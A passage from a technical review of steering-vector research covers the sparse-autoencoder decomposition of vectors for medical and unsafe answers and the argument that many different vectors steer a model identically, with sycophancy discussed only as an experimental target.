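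The test can't show whether the remaining vectors moved the concept, because "good" always stood for positive sentiment. A vector that only favoured the word "good" would also have passed. With the least favourable prompt template, the remaining vectors moved 36% to 46% of the answers the wrong way. Repeating the test with changed answer keys would show whether removing the shared part makes a vector follow the label more closely.

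### Splitting a steering vector into several concepts

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split steering vectors into parts that each have a recognisable effect. They used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, at half and three quarters of each model's depth. One vector contrasted answers to medical research questions with ordinary chatbot answers, and another contrasted unsafe answers with safe ones.

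The method has four steps.

1. Record the state at every token of the answers in both sets.
2. Pair each state from the first set with the most similar state from the second, and subtract.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the differences from 16 directions, with about four active at a time. Each rebuilt difference is a sum of these directions with positive weights.
4. Steer the model with each direction, have another language model describe the effect, and discard directions that are irrelevant, inconsistent or redundant.

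To measure how consistent a direction was, the researchers steered 128 answers with it, had a language model name the main concept in each, and computed the average similarity between these names. The new directions had a higher average than the mean difference in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. For example, for medical answers halfway through Llama's layers, the average was 0.455 for the new directions and 0.176 for the mean difference.

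Part of this gain came from the selection in the last step. Applying the same selection to randomly chosen differences also made them more consistent, though in most settings not as consistent as the autoencoder's directions. Some of the parts were closer to wording than to concepts; for example, one direction in Llama mainly made the model use the word "patients".

The vector for unsafe answers is the most useful case for testing whether a direction still works after part of it is removed. It contained a component for declining requests, which worked against the rest of the vector. Removing this component strengthened the intended behaviour halfway through both models, but at three quarters of the depth the change was small in Qwen and indistinguishable from zero in Llama.

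Removing an unwanted component can thus leave a direction that affects the concept more strongly. But Hiramatsu and colleagues removed a component for another behaviour, and their data contained written answers with no option letters, so they give no direct evidence about removing an answer identifier.

Their pairing step might help with lettered questions, though. If the letter strongly affects the state, the state most similar to that of a sycophantic answer "A" will often be that of an honest answer "A", and subtracting one from the other cancels the letter's effect. There are no such pairs if the answer key is fixed so that the sycophantic answer is always the same letter.

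### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose a researcher removes the letter component from a vector, and the remaining vector makes a model more sycophantic under every key. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that this still doesn't identify the concept's direction, because other vectors would have had the same effect.

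For a weak push, the logits change approximately in proportion to the vector,

$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv,$$

where the matrix $J$, the Jacobian, describes how each logit responds to a small change in each number of the state. If a vector $n$ has no effect on the logits, so that $Jn=0$, then

$$J(v+n)=Jv.$$

Steering with $v+n$ has the same effect as steering with $v$. Since $n$ can have any length, infinitely many vectors with different directions have this effect.

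The argument makes several assumptions.

- The researcher steers at a single layer and judges vectors only by the model's outputs.
- The later layers respond smoothly enough for the approximation to hold.
- The prompts are varied enough for different levels of a trait to produce different states.
- Steering at that layer can change the output at all.
- Some direction has no effect on any logit.

The last assumption is the least secure. The Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt, so $n$ must have no effect on the logits for any prompt. Models also have many more logits than state dimensions, so these sizes alone don't guarantee that such a direction exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions matter in Llama 3.1 8B, and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B. But they counted the directions in which the states vary, which may not be the directions that affect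 the logits, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether the two match.

The researchers also tested the claim by steering both models towards formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector hardly changed how classifiers rated the answers. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

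When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed Qwen's logits 85% to 105% as much as steering did, and Llama's 54% to 84% as much, so these additions did affect the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits even more. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length moves the state $\sqrt 2$ times as far as adding that vector does. If only distance mattered, adding would change the logits about 0.71 times as much as replacing. The measured ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen, so the comparison is no evidence that the added directions were inactive there. In Llama, the ratio was lower, at 0.47 to 0.68.

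In another test, the mean difference and the first principal component had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their effects on the ratings differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. Two vectors that both barely changed a trait would also give this result, so each vector's effect needs to be compared with the unsteered model. The experiments support the claim that steering with many different vectors produces similar ratings for a trait, but they do not show that the vectors have identical effects.

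Even the weaker claim means that ratings alone can't single out a concept direction. Changing the answer key, the wording or the format can rule out some candidates, but no steering test could distinguish $v$ from $v+n$ if $n$ had no effect on any output.

Suppose a layer contains a copy of the answer letter that later layers ignore, and $n$ points along that copy. Steering with $v+n$ then has exactly the same effect as steering with $v$, but a probe along $v+n$ scores A and B differently. A researcher can detect this by scoring unsteered states under both keys.

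Deleting the component along each vector can also distinguish $v$ from $v+n$. Steering adds the same amount to every state, whereas deletion subtracts an amount that depends on the state's score. With $v+n$, that amount would vary with the letter, so deleting $v+n$ could change the model's outputs differently than deleting $v$.

Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest narrowing the choice further by imposing conditions on the directions, such as requiring different concepts to vary independently, using as few directions as possible, or finding the same direction in several kinds of prompt. They did not test whether any of these conditions recovers a unique direction. In lettered questions, the last condition could mean requiring the same direction under every answer key. A direction for the answer the model finds likely would also meet that requirement, unless the questions separated likelihood from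 the concept.
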